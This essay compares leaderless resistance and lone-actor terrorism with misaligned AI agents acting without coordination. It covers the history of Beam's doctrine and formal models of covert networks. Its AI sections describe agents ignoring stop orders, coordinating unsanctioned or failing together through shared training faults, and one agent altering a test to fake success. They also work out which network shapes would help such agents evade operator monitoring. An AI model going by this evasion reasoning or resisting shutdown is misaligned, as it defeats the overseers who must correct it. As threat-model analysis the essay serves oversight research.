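# Leaderless Resistance and Lone-Actor Terrorism as Analogues for Misaligned AIs Acting Without Coordination

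## Leaderless resistance, lone attackers and AIs without a shared command

Leaderless resistance is a strategy of political violence and sabotage in which individuals and cells act for a shared cause, take orders from nobody and have little or no contact with one another. A cell is a small group that acts as a unit and knows little or nothing of other units. According to *Leaderless Resistance, Radical Environmentalism, and Asymmetrical Warfare* (Joosse, 2014), those who adopt this strategy are mostly the weaker side in a very unequal conflict.

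Militants who act without a shared command are hard to infiltrate, and they have no leader for the police to arrest or a government to negotiate with. But they can usually do less than an organisation can. The same trade-off may apply if many AI systems might act against human control with no person or single AI in charge. How much of the experience with militants carries over depends on exactly what a leaderless campaign lacks, and writers on terrorism have used the term "leaderless" loosely.

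### Four forms of organisation

Mareš (2020), in *Leaderless Resistance*, sorts insurgent movements by who is in contact with whom, following a scheme by the political scientists Richard Matthew and George Shambaugh. In a hierarchy, orders pass down through several levels and reports pass back up. Garfinkel (2003), in *Leaderless resistance today*, compares a hierarchy to a corporation, with a leader at the top, an inner circle, managers for tasks such as fundraising, and operatives at the bottom. Cells under a command are a variation in which the leaders direct each cell separately and the cells have no contact with each other. A captured member can therefore betray little beyond his own cell, but a captured leader can still betray a great deal.

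In a network with links, the cells have no superiors and decide what to do by talking to one another directly. Ronfeldt and Arquilla, in *Networks, Netwars, and the Fight for the Future*, use the word "netwar" for conflicts in which the protagonists organise this way. *The New Media and the Rise of Exhortatory Terrorism* (Michael, 2013) describes the accompanying tactic of "swarming", in which scattered groups converge from several directions and then disperse. Its example is the 1999 protests against the World Trade Organization in Seattle, where activists coordinated by mobile phone, radio and constantly updated web pages. In what Mareš calls the diffused model, the cells have no links and only a common goal coordinates them.

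Garfinkel reserves the term "leaderless resistance" for actors with no links to one another. He complains that people apply it to any clandestine organisation with cells, and even to networks with a central hub. The cells must lack "bidirectional vertical command links", meaning that nobody sends orders down to them and hears back. He also describes them as having no explicit communication with one another. That second condition excludes networks of the Seattle kind, although Michael is willing to call many such groups leaderless.

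The word "bidirectional" leaves room for one-way links. An author may publish a tract that sets out aims and names broad classes of enemy, and strangers may act on it without the author ever learning who they are. Garfinkel accepts that such an author can be a kind of leader without taking part in planning. News coverage is also a one-way link, because sympathisers copy the actions that reporters write about and forget the rest.

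Garfinkel classed Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty, a British-based campaign against an animal-testing company, as a clandestine organisation that presented itself as leaderless resistance. The campaign told him that it was "more of a campaign than a group" and had no official members, but somebody ran its mailing list and told supporters when and where to protest. By contrast, he could find no internal communications in the Earth Liberation Front, a movement of environmentalist saboteurs, and no action that needed more than one or two people. Other researchers doubt that such movements were really leaderless. A leaderless movement can also develop leaders over time, since, as Mareš points out, some cells can come to matter more than others and become an informal and later a formal leadership.

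### From Amoss to Beam

The doctrine of leaderless resistance began as advice to American intelligence officers. Ulius Louis Amoss, an American colonel, had served in the Office of Strategic Services, the US intelligence agency of the Second World War, and then ran an intelligence business that Mareš describes as a cover for the CIA. By Mareš's account, he wrote "Leaderless Resistance" in 1953 after a run of disasters in Poland. The Polish secret police had taken control of the leadership of Freedom and Independence, an underground organisation, and used it to deceive the CIA from 1948 to 1952. Hundreds of anti-communist activists were lost as a result. The police also caught parachutists from an American intelligence school in West Germany, because communist agents inside the exile organisations had told Warsaw about them.

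Amoss concluded that large secret organisations could no longer stay secret. He wanted small groups, strictly isolated from one another and from exile politics. Beyond them, he wanted a spontaneous popular movement, which Western intelligence would supply with ideas instead of commanders. He meant the movement to be leaderless only at first. The ideas would in time "produce leaders", he wrote, and on Mareš's reading Western intelligence would then work with those leaders.

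Accounts differ on the date and purpose of Amoss's idea. Beam (1992), in *Leaderless Resistance*, wrote that Amoss first set it out on 17 April 1962 and directed it mainly against a communist takeover of the United States. Garfinkel also places Amoss in the early 1960s and describes him as afraid that communists were about to seize the country. Mareš has the better evidence. He quotes at length from an archived copy of the 1962 printing, which deals with Eastern Europe. Amoss had died in 1961, so 17 April 1962 is the date of a posthumous reprint. Beam's version may still have some basis, since Mareš mentions that people allegedly discussed the idea as a plan for an America under communist occupation.

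How the doctrine reached the American far right is also in dispute. Most accounts start with Beam in the 1980s, but Kaplan (1997), in an article also titled *Leaderless Resistance*, starts in the early 1970s with Joseph Tommasi, a young neo-Nazi organiser from the Los Angeles area, and his National Socialist Liberation Front. Lewis and Ingram (2023), in *Founding Fathers of the Modern American Neo-Nazi Movement*, report that Tommasi founded the Front in 1969 as a youth wing of a larger neo-Nazi party and that it did little until the party expelled him in 1973 or 1974. He then gave up on winning a mass following and called for armed struggle by the few who were willing. A member of the old party later shot him dead. A group with a founder, a name and leaflets hardly meets Garfinkel's definition, so the Front is better described as the beginnings of the method than as an example of it. Kaplan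 also credits Beam with the comprehensive definition.

Louis Beam, a Vietnam veteran and Ku Klux Klan organiser from Texas, published his essay against hierarchy in an internal Klan newsletter in 1983. In 1987 federal prosecutors charged him and thirteen others over an alleged plot to overthrow the government, and a jury acquitted them all. Beam then founded a magazine, *The Seditionist*, and republished the essay there in 1992. That version spread through the United States and, once it was online, well beyond. Beam took from Amoss the argument that informers can destroy any hierarchical organisation from within, but he turned it against the US federal government. Mareš notes that he also gave the movement's own propagandists the role that Amoss had reserved for an intelligence service. Garfinkel suspects that Beam had a personal motive too, because preaching resistance without leaders could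 make him its leading thinker.

### Who counts as acting alone

A lone actor is one attacker, whereas leaderless resistance is a campaign. PONARS Eurasia's *The Boston Bombings* observes that writers often use the terms interchangeably, and several researchers object to this. Mareš wants to reserve "leaderless resistance" for a wave of subversive acts that shares a body of ideas, and he does not think an attacker joins such a campaign merely by naming earlier attackers as his inspiration. Sweeney, in *Leaderless Resistance and the Truly Leaderless*, reached a similar view after comparing the research literature with the manifesto of the Phineas Priesthood. He argues that people who adopt a leaderless concept supplied by a movement differ from people who develop their own ideology outside any movement.

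*Lone-Actor Terrorism* (Pantucci, Ellis and Chaplais, 2015) reviewed more than fifty publications and found no consistent definition of a lone actor. Most authors agree that a lone actor takes no direction from a group, unlike a "solo terrorist", who attacks by himself but on a group's instructions. They disagree on the rest, largely because few attackers are strictly isolated. Investigators usually find that the attacker had contact with other people, and often that he had let someone know what he intended, which is called "leakage".

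Definitions of a lone actor differ in how much contact with others they allow. A man might plan an attack by himself after years on an extremist internet forum, where he occasionally exchanged messages with members of a terrorist group. The Danish Security and Intelligence Service would not call him a lone actor, because it excludes anyone who has been in contact with a terrorist group or other radicalised people, even if the contact had nothing to do with the attack. The sociologist Ramón Spaaij probably would. His definition requires that the attacker operate individually, belong to no organised group or network, and devise and direct the attack without outside command. The Dutch institute COT includes even former members of a group, provided that the attack came about without anyone else's direct influence, advice or support. Under that definition, a single useful tip in the messages might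 disqualify him.

Researchers also disagree about whether an attacker with helpers counts as a lone actor. Spaaij counts only individuals. Other researchers include pairs, some include trios, and Pantucci has proposed a category of "lone wolf packs" for small groups that act under their own direction. The 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, the attack that writers most often link to Beam's doctrine, had two perpetrators, so whether a dataset of lone actors includes it depends only on the dataset's definition. Pantucci and colleagues conclude that many studies are measuring slightly different things. Any figure for how often lone actors succeed, or how the police catch them, therefore depends partly on who was in the sample.

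A workable definition of a lone actor is a person who plans and carries out an attack without orders or material help from a group. He still counts as a lone actor if he has online acquaintances or if a relative knew of the plan and kept quiet.

### AI agents and three routes to similar action

The comparison concerns large AI models like those behind present-day chatbots. Such a model consists of its weights, a vast set of numbers that the developer's computers adjust during training until the model performs well. Anyone who has the weights can run copies of the model, called instances. A company with a popular model runs a great many instances at once, each handling its own conversation or task, usually without information about the others. An instance that takes actions through tools, such as running code or using the internet, is called an AI agent.

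A misaligned AI pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. The aim may be minor. For example, an agent told to fix a faulty program might alter the test instead, so that the program appears to work. The more serious worry is that agents will resist correction or work against the people who are supposed to control them.

Suppose one afternoon two hundred agents at different companies, all instances of the same model, ignore an instruction to stop. They may have a shared command, meaning a person, group or AI whose instructions they all follow. A thief who runs two hundred copies of a stolen model and gives them all the same orders would be such a commander, as would an agent that assigns work to the others.

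The AIs may also have communicated. Perhaps they found a place to leave each other messages and agreed on a plan, with nobody in charge. If their operators did not intend them to communicate this way, this is unsanctioned coordination.

Alternatively, the two hundred instances may have exchanged nothing. They all came out of the same training, and if that training left a fault that a certain kind of situation triggers, every instance that meets the situation may respond in the same way, much as calculators from one bad batch give the same wrong answer. This is called correlated behaviour, in which separate actors do the same thing without communicating because they share a cause, such as their training or a trigger.

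Only evidence of links, such as a message or an order that reached all the agents, can settle which of these happened; the similarity of their acts cannot. Correlated behaviour alone has the form of leaderless resistance in Garfinkel's narrow sense, while agents that message one another are closer to the activists in Seattle. Beam was counting on correlated behaviour when he argued that nobody needs to issue orders, because people with the same outlook and philosophy will react to events in the same way. According to Michael, the strategy requires enough common ideology for people to act on their own initiative and still work towards the same goals.

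A text that many agents happen to read is hard to classify. Garfinkel's inspirational author chooses broad aims and leaves the rest to his readers. Someone who uses a web page to order every agent that opens it to carry out a particular act is better regarded as a commander, even though the agents don't report back to him. If the page only describes an event, and the agents all react to it in the same way, the page is a shared trigger.

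### What corresponds to what

The analogy between militants and AIs is an inference, since terrorism researchers were not considering AI when they wrote about Beam or Amoss. Some parts of the analogy are better supported than others.

| In a militant campaign | Among AIs |
|---|---|
| Individual militant | AI agent |
| Cell | A few agents that work as a unit, out of contact with other agents |
| Shared ideology | Shared training, and the weights that result from it |
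| Leader or headquarters | The person, group or AI whose instructions the agents follow |
| Author of an inspirational tract | Author of a text that many agents read |
| State, with its police and intelligence services | Developers and governments |

The analogy is loosest where it pairs ideology with training. A militant picks up his ideology from opponents of the state, usually as an adult, and can abandon it. Developers, who take the state's place in the analogy, train the models themselves and so unintentionally produce the closest thing the models have to a common cause. AI actors are also harder to count than militants, because two hundred instances of one model could be two hundred separate actors or a single actor in many places.

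The comparison is about organisation, meaning who is in contact with whom, who gives orders, and what the authorities can do about it. It does not extend to motives, since militants act out of hatred, grievance or conviction, and an AI agent could do uncoordinated harm without any of these. Putting the developer in the state's place does not imply that the developer is a tyrant or that the agents are justified in rebelling. The comparison also leaves open whether an AI can be blamed as a person who plans a killing can.

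## How isolation buys security and costs capability

A link between two members of a clandestine group lets them share knowledge, teach skills, hand over money and give orders. But it also endangers them both, because the police may notice the contact and either member, once caught, can name the other. Kilberg (2012), in *A Basic Model Explaining Terrorist Group Organizational Structure*, argues that security and efficiency shape the structure of any terrorist group and often compete. Most earlier research had looked at single groups, so Kilberg coded the structures of the 246 most prolific groups active between 1970 and 2007, which were responsible for more than 40,000 attacks.

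In leaderless resistance, individuals and cells give up nearly all their links to one another. Formal models of covert networks can help identify the benefits and drawbacks of this isolation.

### A group of six

*The influence of secrecy on the communication structure of covert networks* (Lindelauf, Borm and Hamers, 2009) scores each possible arrangement of a group for information and secrecy. *Mathematical Models of Radicalization and Terrorism* (Chuang and D'Orsogna, 2019), a review of the field, sets out the formulas.

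The information score depends on how many steps a message needs. For each member, count the steps on the shortest route to every other member, then add up the counts for the whole group to get a total distance T. For a group of n members,

information = n(n − 1) / T

If everybody has a direct link to everybody else, T equals n(n − 1) and the score is 1. The score falls as messages have to pass through more people.

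For the secrecy score, suppose the authorities catch one member, and that each member is equally likely to be the one they catch. Each of his links then gives away the person at the other end with probability p. The score is the share of the group that the authorities can be expected not to have found. If the group has m links in all,

secrecy = (n² − n − 2pm) / n²

The value of the network is the first score multiplied by the second.

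A group of six could have no links, form a star in which the only links join one central member to each of the other five, or have all its members in direct contact, which takes fifteen links. In the star, the centre is one step from everyone and the other five are two steps from each other, so T is 50 and the information score is 30/50, or 0.6. The table gives the results for a low chance of exposure (p = 0.1) and a high one (p = 0.9).

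| Arrangement | Links | Information | Secrecy, p = 0.1 | Value, p = 0.1 | Secrecy, p = 0.9 | Value, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconnected | 0 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Star | 5 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.35 |
| All connected | 15 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The fully connected group does best when links rarely expose anyone, because its ten extra links then reduce secrecy very little compared with the star. When links usually expose people, those ten links remove nearly all the group's secrecy, and the star does best. The star is also better than any other arrangement with only five links, the minimum needed to keep six people in contact, because it is the only one that keeps everybody within two steps of everybody else.

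With six members, the star scores (18 − 6p)/36 and the fully connected group scores (30 − 30p)/36, so the two are equal at p = 0.5. The same algebra gives 0.5 for any group of more than two. Nasution and Elfida (2013), in *Terrorist Network*, state the general result that the fully connected group beats every other connected network when p is below 0.5, and the star beats every other when p is above 0.5.

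Among AI agents, p would be the chance that an operator who catches one agent can identify another from their contact. An operator raises p by keeping and reading full records of the messages agents send each other. On this model, unmonitored agents would do best in open contact with one another, while closely monitored agents would do better to send all their messages through a single agent.

### When the centre is easier to find

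The star scores well partly because the calculation assumes that the police are equally likely to catch any member. According to the notes to *R/secrecy.R*, a program that calculates these scores, this assumption is fair for the first phase of an operation. Later, central members are more likely to attract attention. A second version of the secrecy score therefore assumes that a member's chance of being caught rises with the number of his links, and that his capture exposes all his contacts.

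In a ring, unlike the star, each of the six members is linked only to two neighbours. If capture always exposes a member's contacts but everyone is equally likely to be caught, the star scores 0.33 and the ring 0.28. If the central member is the most likely to be caught, the star drops to 0.25, while the ring stays at 0.28 because all its members are equally central. For larger groups, Lindelauf and colleagues find that the best arrangement under this second assumption is a reinforced ring (a ring with extra links across it) or a wheel (a ring with a hub in the middle). If they judge a network by its longest route instead of its average one, windmill-shaped networks, which have small clusters around a common centre, come close to the best.

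None of these arrangements is leaderless resistance. Even the ring lets a message travel from any member to any other.

### Why full isolation scores zero

The six unconnected members have the highest possible secrecy score. If the authorities catch one, they learn of nobody else, so five of the six remain undiscovered for any p. But no message can reach anybody, so T is infinite and the information score is zero. The value is the product of the two scores, so it is also zero, even if secrecy is given more weight.

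The zero score is less damning than it looks, because Lindelauf and colleagues compared only connected networks, and the zero comes from applying their formula to a case they never ranked. The formula also gives zero for two separate cells of three people, even when everyone within each cell is in contact, because one pair of members with no route between them makes T infinite. That is an odd result, since three people who work closely together can plainly achieve something.

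Suppose we change the formulas in two ways. First, we score each pair separately and take the average, counting a pair in direct contact as 1, a pair two steps apart as 0.5, and a pair with no route between them as 0. Second, we let exposure spread. In the original formula a captured member can give away only his own contacts, but police who arrest those contacts will question them too. With p at 0.9, on average only 13 per cent of the star's members then stay hidden, since nearly every capture leads to the centre and from there to everybody else. The star's value is 0.09. The two trios keep about half their members hidden, because no capture in one can lead to the other, and their value is 0.20.

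So when captures spread, small unconnected cells can beat a group with a hub. This fits Amoss's advice, which followed the capture of an underground leadership in Poland. But six people with no contact still score zero, and at p = 0.1 the fully connected group is the best. These results support splitting into cells much more strongly than acting entirely alone.

Neither version of the formula accounts for information from outside the group, such as tracts and news coverage, which act as one-way links. Unlike links between members, these are safe for the campaign, because an author who doesn't know his readers cannot betray them. AIs also have their common training as a source of such information.

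How much this matters depends on how much of the information members need can come from outside. Suppose outside sources give every member some share of it, and links supply the rest to the extent that the original information score allows. At p = 0.9, six isolated members do better than the star once the outside share exceeds about 58 per cent. At p = 0.1, the share has to exceed about 95 per cent before isolation beats both the star and the fully connected group. The precise figures depend on the formula, but isolation becomes attractive when contact is dangerous and the members already know most of what they need.

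Members cannot learn from a tract or common training what the others are doing this week, or that one of them has failed and somebody must take over his part. They cannot get money or extra people this way either, and the model leaves out both. A campaign that depends on this kind of outside information is therefore best suited to acts that one actor can complete with what he already has.

Other models do not treat contact as indispensable. Nasution and Elfida describe one in which the authorities divide limited scrutiny among the members. They find some members directly and others through people they have already caught, and each discovery harms the organisation. Links bring both benefit and risk, and a group without them is not worthless by definition. If the risk outweighs the benefit for every possible link, the best structure has no links, which Nasution and Elfida call "anarchy". If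 some links are worth having, the member whom the authorities are least likely to find should be at the top, linked to the members they are most likely to find. The person at the top holds information about the others, so his capture would do the most harm, while members who will probably be caught anyway lose little by being known to him.

*A game of hide and seek in networks* (2020) models a leader who designs a network and chooses where to hide in it. Her best design may leave some members isolated and connect the others either in a circle or as a core with a periphery. Among connected networks, she is hardest to find when half the members are on the periphery, each linked to one member of the core. A leader can therefore have good reason to isolate some members while still running an organisation, so the presence of an isolated member does not prove that a campaign is leaderless.

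### How real networks strike the balance

The evidence that militants follow these models is mixed. *On heterogeneous covert networks* tests Lindelauf and colleagues' framework on Jemaah Islamiyah, the Islamist group behind the 2002 Bali bombing, and reports that it explains most aspects of the network. The operation had two teams, each with full contact among its members, and a command team that visited and coordinated both. The original model could not explain why some contacts carried more risk than others. In the adjusted version, as Chuang and D'Orsogna describe it, the best network gives the pair with the riskiest contact as few links as possible to everyone else. This is one case, and a model with several versions will fit one case fairly easily. *Understanding Terrorist Network Topologies and Their Resilience Against Disruption* adds the case of a heroin distribution network in New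 York, and argues that networks which balance secrecy and information also cope well with losing their best-connected members.

Other evidence points the opposite way. Chuang and D'Orsogna report a study of the cells behind attacks in Madrid and at five places in South-East Asia, all of which grew denser and more cohesive as they prepared and did not seem to reorganise much for secrecy. One explanation is that rearranging old ties between people of different temperaments and abilities takes time and trouble, so members put their effort into the operation instead unless they feel threatened with detection. The same researchers suggest that the authorities might encourage a false sense of security, then step in once the cell is dense enough for one intervention to expose most of it.

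In another model that Chuang and D'Orsogna review, every member of a group is linked to every other, and the capture of one exposes all. If the authorities detect each link with probability p, they will probably find any such group of at least 1/(2p²) members, which is fifty at p = 0.1 and thirteen at p = 0.2. Doubling the chance of detection cuts the safe size to about a quarter, so moderate improvements in surveillance could force a large, densely connected group to break up into small ones.

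Researchers disagree about how secrecy affects a network's structure. Everton and Cunningham, in *Dark Network Resilience in a Hostile Environment*, set out two conflicting hypotheses. The first is that groups that put secrecy before efficiency become sparse and decentralised. The second is that they become centralised and dense, because a central coordinator keeps messages from passing through many hands, where they could leak, and because close ties build solidarity. The six-member example suggests how both could be right. The star has few links but is as centralised as a network can be, so a sparse network need not be decentralised. The formula has no term for solidarity. A man whose closest friends are all in the group may be less willing to inform on them, in which case extra links would lower p as well as raise m.

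Crossley observes that the structures of real covert networks vary with their strategies for keeping secrets and their conditions, although early researchers assumed that the wish to avoid detection would lead to particular structures. *The Efficiency/Security Trade-off in Criminal Networks* (Morselli, Giguère and Petit, 2007) offers a partial explanation for this variation. Drug traffickers must keep delivering to make money, so they have to deal with each other often and a busy core develops. Terrorists with an ideological aim can wait much longer between actions and use slower, less direct communication. The balance between efficiency and security therefore depends on how soon the group must act, which the formula leaves out. By the same reasoning, misaligned AIs with no deadline could tolerate more isolation than AIs that expected their operators to replace them within weeks.

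### What leaders lose when they cut contact

Terrorist networks often lose links between members because the authorities have made those links more dangerous. In *Rational Terrorists and Optimal Network Structure*, Enders and Su (2007) consider the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when the Patriot Act gave the authorities more freedom to attack terrorist networks directly. They argue that rational terrorists will respond by reorganising to be harder to penetrate. Because this changes how well members can communicate, Enders and Su also expect it to change the type, complexity and success rate of the attacks that groups attempt. Such pressure may therefore change the threat as well as reduce it.

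Chuang and D'Orsogna give several examples of such reorganisation. When the leader of al-Muhajiroun, a British Islamist group, left the country, his followers created offshoots, kept recruiting and moved towards online communication. Al-Qaeda started with a command structure like a company's but loosened it under the scrutiny that followed the 2001 attacks. Researchers who analysed texts about the group found that communication within its cells declined over a decade. Al-Qaeda also encouraged its affiliates to operate independently within a wider network. Some writers call the result "leaderless jihad", although the affiliates were organisations and would not meet Garfinkel's definition. Pressure does not always flatten a network. A study of the wider Salafi jihadist movement between 1989 and 2003 found that links were at first spread roughly at random but became concentrated on a few very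 well-connected people as members came and went.

In *The Terrorist's Dilemma* (2013), the political scientist Jacob Shapiro examines how secrecy weakens leaders' control over militant groups. Some members are more violent than their leaders think wise, and some waste the group's money or keep it for themselves. Leaders can restrain them only by giving instructions, asking for reports and checking accounts, which creates contacts and records that the police may find. Leaders who cut contact to protect the group lose much of their control over whom it attacks and how it spends its money. Lindelauf and colleagues' formula does not account for this loss because it measures how easily information travels and assumes that everyone will use it for the same purpose.

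Al-Qaeda lost control of the affiliate that became Islamic State, which quickly turned into one of its strongest rivals. According to Chuang and D'Orsogna, one drawback of letting affiliates run themselves is that they may splinter and turn against the old command.

Members who make their own decisions can also harm the group without being disloyal. Enders and Jindapon (2010), in *Network Externalities and the Structure of Terror Networks*, compare a network whose leadership sets everyone's level of effort and contact with one where each member chooses his own. The members' choices may not be best for the group. For example, a member who makes a new contact gets the benefit, but part of the risk falls on everyone he already knows.

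A person or AI commanding many agents would face a version of Shapiro's dilemma. An operator might find any correction or progress report, but a commander who cuts off these messages to stay hidden can no longer redirect agents that have misunderstood their orders. The commander would lose less control over agents whose aims closely match the commander's own.

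## The view that a campaign without leaders is hard to stop

Leaders who cut contact with their followers lose control of them, but this is a problem only if the followers need instructions. Louis Beam thought that they did not. Beam's 1992 essay rests on two premises and a conclusion:

1. A government with enough resources and determination can penetrate any hierarchy and destroy it from within.
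2. People who share an outlook react to events in the same way.
3. They therefore need no orders, and a campaign can do without the hierarchy that exposes it.

Beam supports the first premise by arguing that an informer in a hierarchy can destroy everything below his own level and often people above it too. Electronic surveillance adds to the danger because it can reveal the chain of command. Beam considers the Soviet solution of secret cells under a central headquarters, but this requires money, outside support and a good deal of organisation, which his movement lacked. He therefore calls leaderless resistance "a child of necessity". Beam mostly asserts the first premise, and the Polish disaster behind Amoss's advice is better evidence for it than anything in Beam's essay.

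The argument depends on the second premise, because the first shows only that hierarchies are dangerous. If the second is false, isolated followers might do nothing, or commit unrelated acts that never add up to a campaign. Beam offers little support for the second premise. He says that members of any movement know the same philosophy, and that newspapers, leaflets and computers keep them informed of the same events. His main historical example is the committees of correspondence of the American Revolution, which he says used very similar tactics without central direction. But by his own account the committees passed information from colony to colony, so their example cannot show that people without links will act alike.

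Beam also expects some followers to "take their cue from others who precede them". This is easier to believe, since an imitator only has to hear of an earlier act and approve of it.

Louis Beam's argument for leaderless resistance does not depend on a particular political cause. The Southern Poverty Law Center's *Louis Beam* (2010) reproduces part of the 1983 version of his essay, in which he recommends the method for resisting communism. By 1992 he had replaced communism with "state tyranny" and kept the same case against hierarchy. His main claim is that one informer can bring down a whole hierarchy, but the authorities would have to find a thousand separate cells one at a time.

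### No links to map

Garfinkel wrote to help governments fight such campaigns, but he agreed with Beam that they defeat an important police method, network analysis. Many commentators recommended it against terrorists after the attacks of September 2001. Investigators draw a graph of people and the contacts between them, then use it to find members they had not known about and to identify the people who connect the rest. By Garfinkel's account, the French colonel Yves Godard used this method to end the insurgents' bombing campaign in Algeria between 1955 and 1957, building a map of the network with informants and torture. MI5, the British security service, and the IRA later used a form of it against each other.

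The method works only if there are contacts to find. A conventional organisation has plenty, because it needs money, training, supplies and recruits. Many of these contacts keep the organisation going and have little to do with any particular attack. Garfinkel regards a leaderless campaign as an ideology, which needs no such upkeep. Each participant may also act only once, so investigators have few chances to connect him with anyone.

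Investigators could instead try to identify the people who read a movement's publications. Garfinkel expects this to fail even if it were legal, because investigators could not tell from a list of readers why they were reading. The list would include journalists, students, search engine crawlers and Garfinkel himself, who came across a pamphlet against nonviolence during his research.

His argument is strongest for people who act entirely alone. In a cell of several people, the members are linked to each other, so police who catch one may be able to find the others.

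### News coverage in place of a leader

Garfinkel argues that news coverage leads strangers to choose similar acts even though nobody gives them orders. He describes the coverage as creating a "positive feedback marketplace" for ideas and actions. It gives sympathisers successful acts to copy, and the most spectacular acts also attract new people. The campaign's tactics can therefore change over time without anyone teaching new ones or deciding on the change.

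This supplies much of what Beam's second premise lacks. If people read the same reports, they do not need to be so alike that they would each choose the same act independently. But the campaign then depends on publicity. Garfinkel thinks an ideology of this kind needs a constant stream of new actions to keep its followers interested and give an impression of progress. Reporters also choose stories for their own reasons, so the acts that spread most widely may do little for the cause.

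The Earth Liberation Front had press officers who received anonymous messages about its actions and passed them to journalists, but said they took no part in the actions. Garfinkel attributes much of the movement's success to these officers, because they secured extensive and often friendly coverage and one appeared before Congress. The movement could also benefit from crimes that had nothing to do with it. Outsiders could not be sure whether a fire claimed in its name was set by a sympathiser or, for example, by someone committing insurance fraud, and the claim could inspire imitators either way.

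### No "off" switch

Garfinkel argues that a campaign with no membership lists, financial records or direct communication between its members leaves its opponents nobody to negotiate with and has no procedure for ending the violence, even after a victory. An organisation, by contrast, can order its members to stop once it has got what it wanted.

Garfinkel also sees no reason for such a campaign to become more moderate. Organisations usually want to survive, and violence puts their survival at risk, so a militant group that acquires property, staff and political standing has something to lose. His examples of groups that had largely moved beyond terrorism are the IRA and, more debatably, Hezbollah. In a leaderless campaign, people who become more moderate simply leave, while their writings and reports of their actions stay in circulation and attract new recruits. The Earth Liberation Front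 might have no members for a time, until one or two people discovered its texts and acted in its name.

Severe punishment might make matters worse. Garfinkel cites a leftist magazine's complaint that an activist received more than 22 years in prison for setting fire to three vehicles, while a drunk driver who killed a woman received ten. He feared such comparisons would make the cause look just and attract recruits. He suggested treating the violence as a public health problem and giving nonviolent campaigners a real part in policy debates. He also proposed publicising the harm to bystanders, because the activists took pride in their precision.

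### The record of Garfinkel's cases

Garfinkel's main example of a leaderless campaign is the Earth Liberation Front. He cited an FBI estimate from early 2002 that it and the related Animal Liberation Front had committed about 600 criminal acts in the United States since 1996, causing more than $42 million in damage. He knew of no death or injury from an action claimed by the Earth Liberation Front, but noted that people claim actions only afterwards and would presumably not claim one that had killed somebody.

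Later research supports part of his case. *An Overview of Bombing and Arson Attacks by Environmental and Animal Rights Extremists* (Chermak, Freilich and colleagues, 2013) counted 239 such attacks between 1995 and 2010, none of them fatal. The police made at least one arrest in only about 34 per cent of cases. Few of the convicted offenders had taken part in lawful protest, so police who watched the movements' public activities would have missed most of them. Several of the most active offenders continued their attacks for years before anyone caught them.

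The same data point to informal groups and repeat offenders more than to many unconnected individuals. Chermak and colleagues count 147 links between 59 convicted people and crimes, and seven of those people account for 65 of the links. Only about 5 per cent of the entries for offenders describe lone actors, while nearly 79 per cent describe members of informal groups. One cell, known as the Family, was responsible for more than 20 attacks. According to Deshpande and Ernst (2012), in *Countering Ecoterrorism in the United States*, the Family caused more than $40 million in property damage between 1996 and 2001, which is close to the FBI's total for both movements over nearly the same period. The two estimates may not count the same things, but they suggest that one cell did most of the damage.

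A campaign this concentrated is easier to stop than Beam's thousand cells. Attacks fell sharply in 2006, and Chermak and colleagues suggest that the peaks and troughs may follow the activity and arrest of particular cells. But the attacks never stopped altogether, and they rose again in 2010, much as Garfinkel would have expected. Lone actors may also be more common than conviction records show, because a person with no accomplices has nobody to inform on him and is less likely to be caught.

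The campaign Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty had a more visible effect on its opponents. By the end of 2002 the animal-testing company it targeted had lost its commercial banks and its insurer, and the British government had stepped in to provide both services. The campaign had 5,000 subscribers on its British mailing list, and somebody was obtaining confidential documents and distributing them to volunteers. It claimed to operate legally and not to know who was breaking the law. Garfinkel attributes its success to "a great deal of organization and coordination", so it is poor evidence for what a leaderless campaign can do.

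Garfinkel also lists six attacks or plots by Islamist extremists between 1992 and 2002 that were not obviously part of an organised campaign. He concedes that appearances can mislead. A campaign can look leaderless because nobody has found the leader. When El-Sayyid Nosair killed Rabbi Meir Kahane in New York in 1990, the police thought he had acted alone, although 47 boxes of evidence from his home indicated that he belonged to an international movement.

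Garfinkel stresses that these campaigns are hard to stop, but he does not think they win. He calls the adoption of leaderless resistance "an admission of failure", a last resort for movements that lack broad support and fear informers. Political change requires organisation and collective decisions, and leaderless resistance provides neither. He also considers it unstable, because successful activists attract fan clubs and support groups, which create links that investigators can map.

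### Networks that do communicate

In their 2001 chapter *The Advent of Netwar (Revisited)*, Arquilla and Ronfeldt make a similar case for networks whose members talk to one another. In the purest form, every member can contact every other. Ideally there is no headquarters, and so "no precise heart or head that can be targeted". Members know what to do without orders because they share a doctrine, an idea for which Arquilla and Ronfeldt quote Beam. An attacker can usually find only parts of such a network at a time, and may believe he has disabled it when the rest is intact and waiting for another opportunity.

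Arquilla and Ronfeldt also argue that networks are hard to stop partly because governments divide their work among agencies. A network's activities may fall partly under the police, partly under the military and partly under the intelligence services, so no single agency is clearly responsible for the response. They conclude that hierarchies have difficulty fighting networks, and that governments need to build their own networks across agencies and borders.

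Their evidence is a list of ten prominent conflicts between 1994 and 2000, including drug cartels, the Seattle protests and two wars in Chechnya. They count five as substantial successes for the networked side, three as limited successes, the second Chechen war as a failure, and the campaign against the government of Burma as undecided. Because they chose conflicts that had made the front pages, they probably left out networks that failed early and unnoticed. They also warn against overselling networks, because enthusiasts once thought guerrillas were unstoppable, but guerrillas have often lost.

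The list offers little support for leaderless resistance in Garfinkel's narrow sense. Arquilla and Ronfeldt say that a fully connected network must be capable of constant, dense communication. They think shared doctrine reduces the need for instructions, whereas Beam wants doctrine to replace communication almost entirely.

### Agents with the same training

Beam's second premise looks more plausible for AIs than for the people he wrote about. Instances of one model share any fault that training left in the weights, while militants who have read the same tract still differ in temperament, skill and courage. If such a fault made two hundred agents ignore an instruction to stop, an operator would have no messages between them to intercept, and stopping one agent would not stop the rest.

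A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose the two hundred agents are in contact and an operator who catches one can trace all the others. Even if the operator has only a 1 per cent chance of catching each agent, the chance of catching at least one, and therefore all of them, is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. If the agents have no contact and the operator has a 99 per cent chance of catching each, the chance that at least one escapes is the same, about 87 per cent.

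The calculation assumes that each agent is caught independently. But agents with the same fault might also give themselves away in the same way, so a test that detects one could detect them all. The calculation also doesn't measure how much harm the escaped agents would do. On average, only two of the isolated agents would escape, and they might achieve very little.

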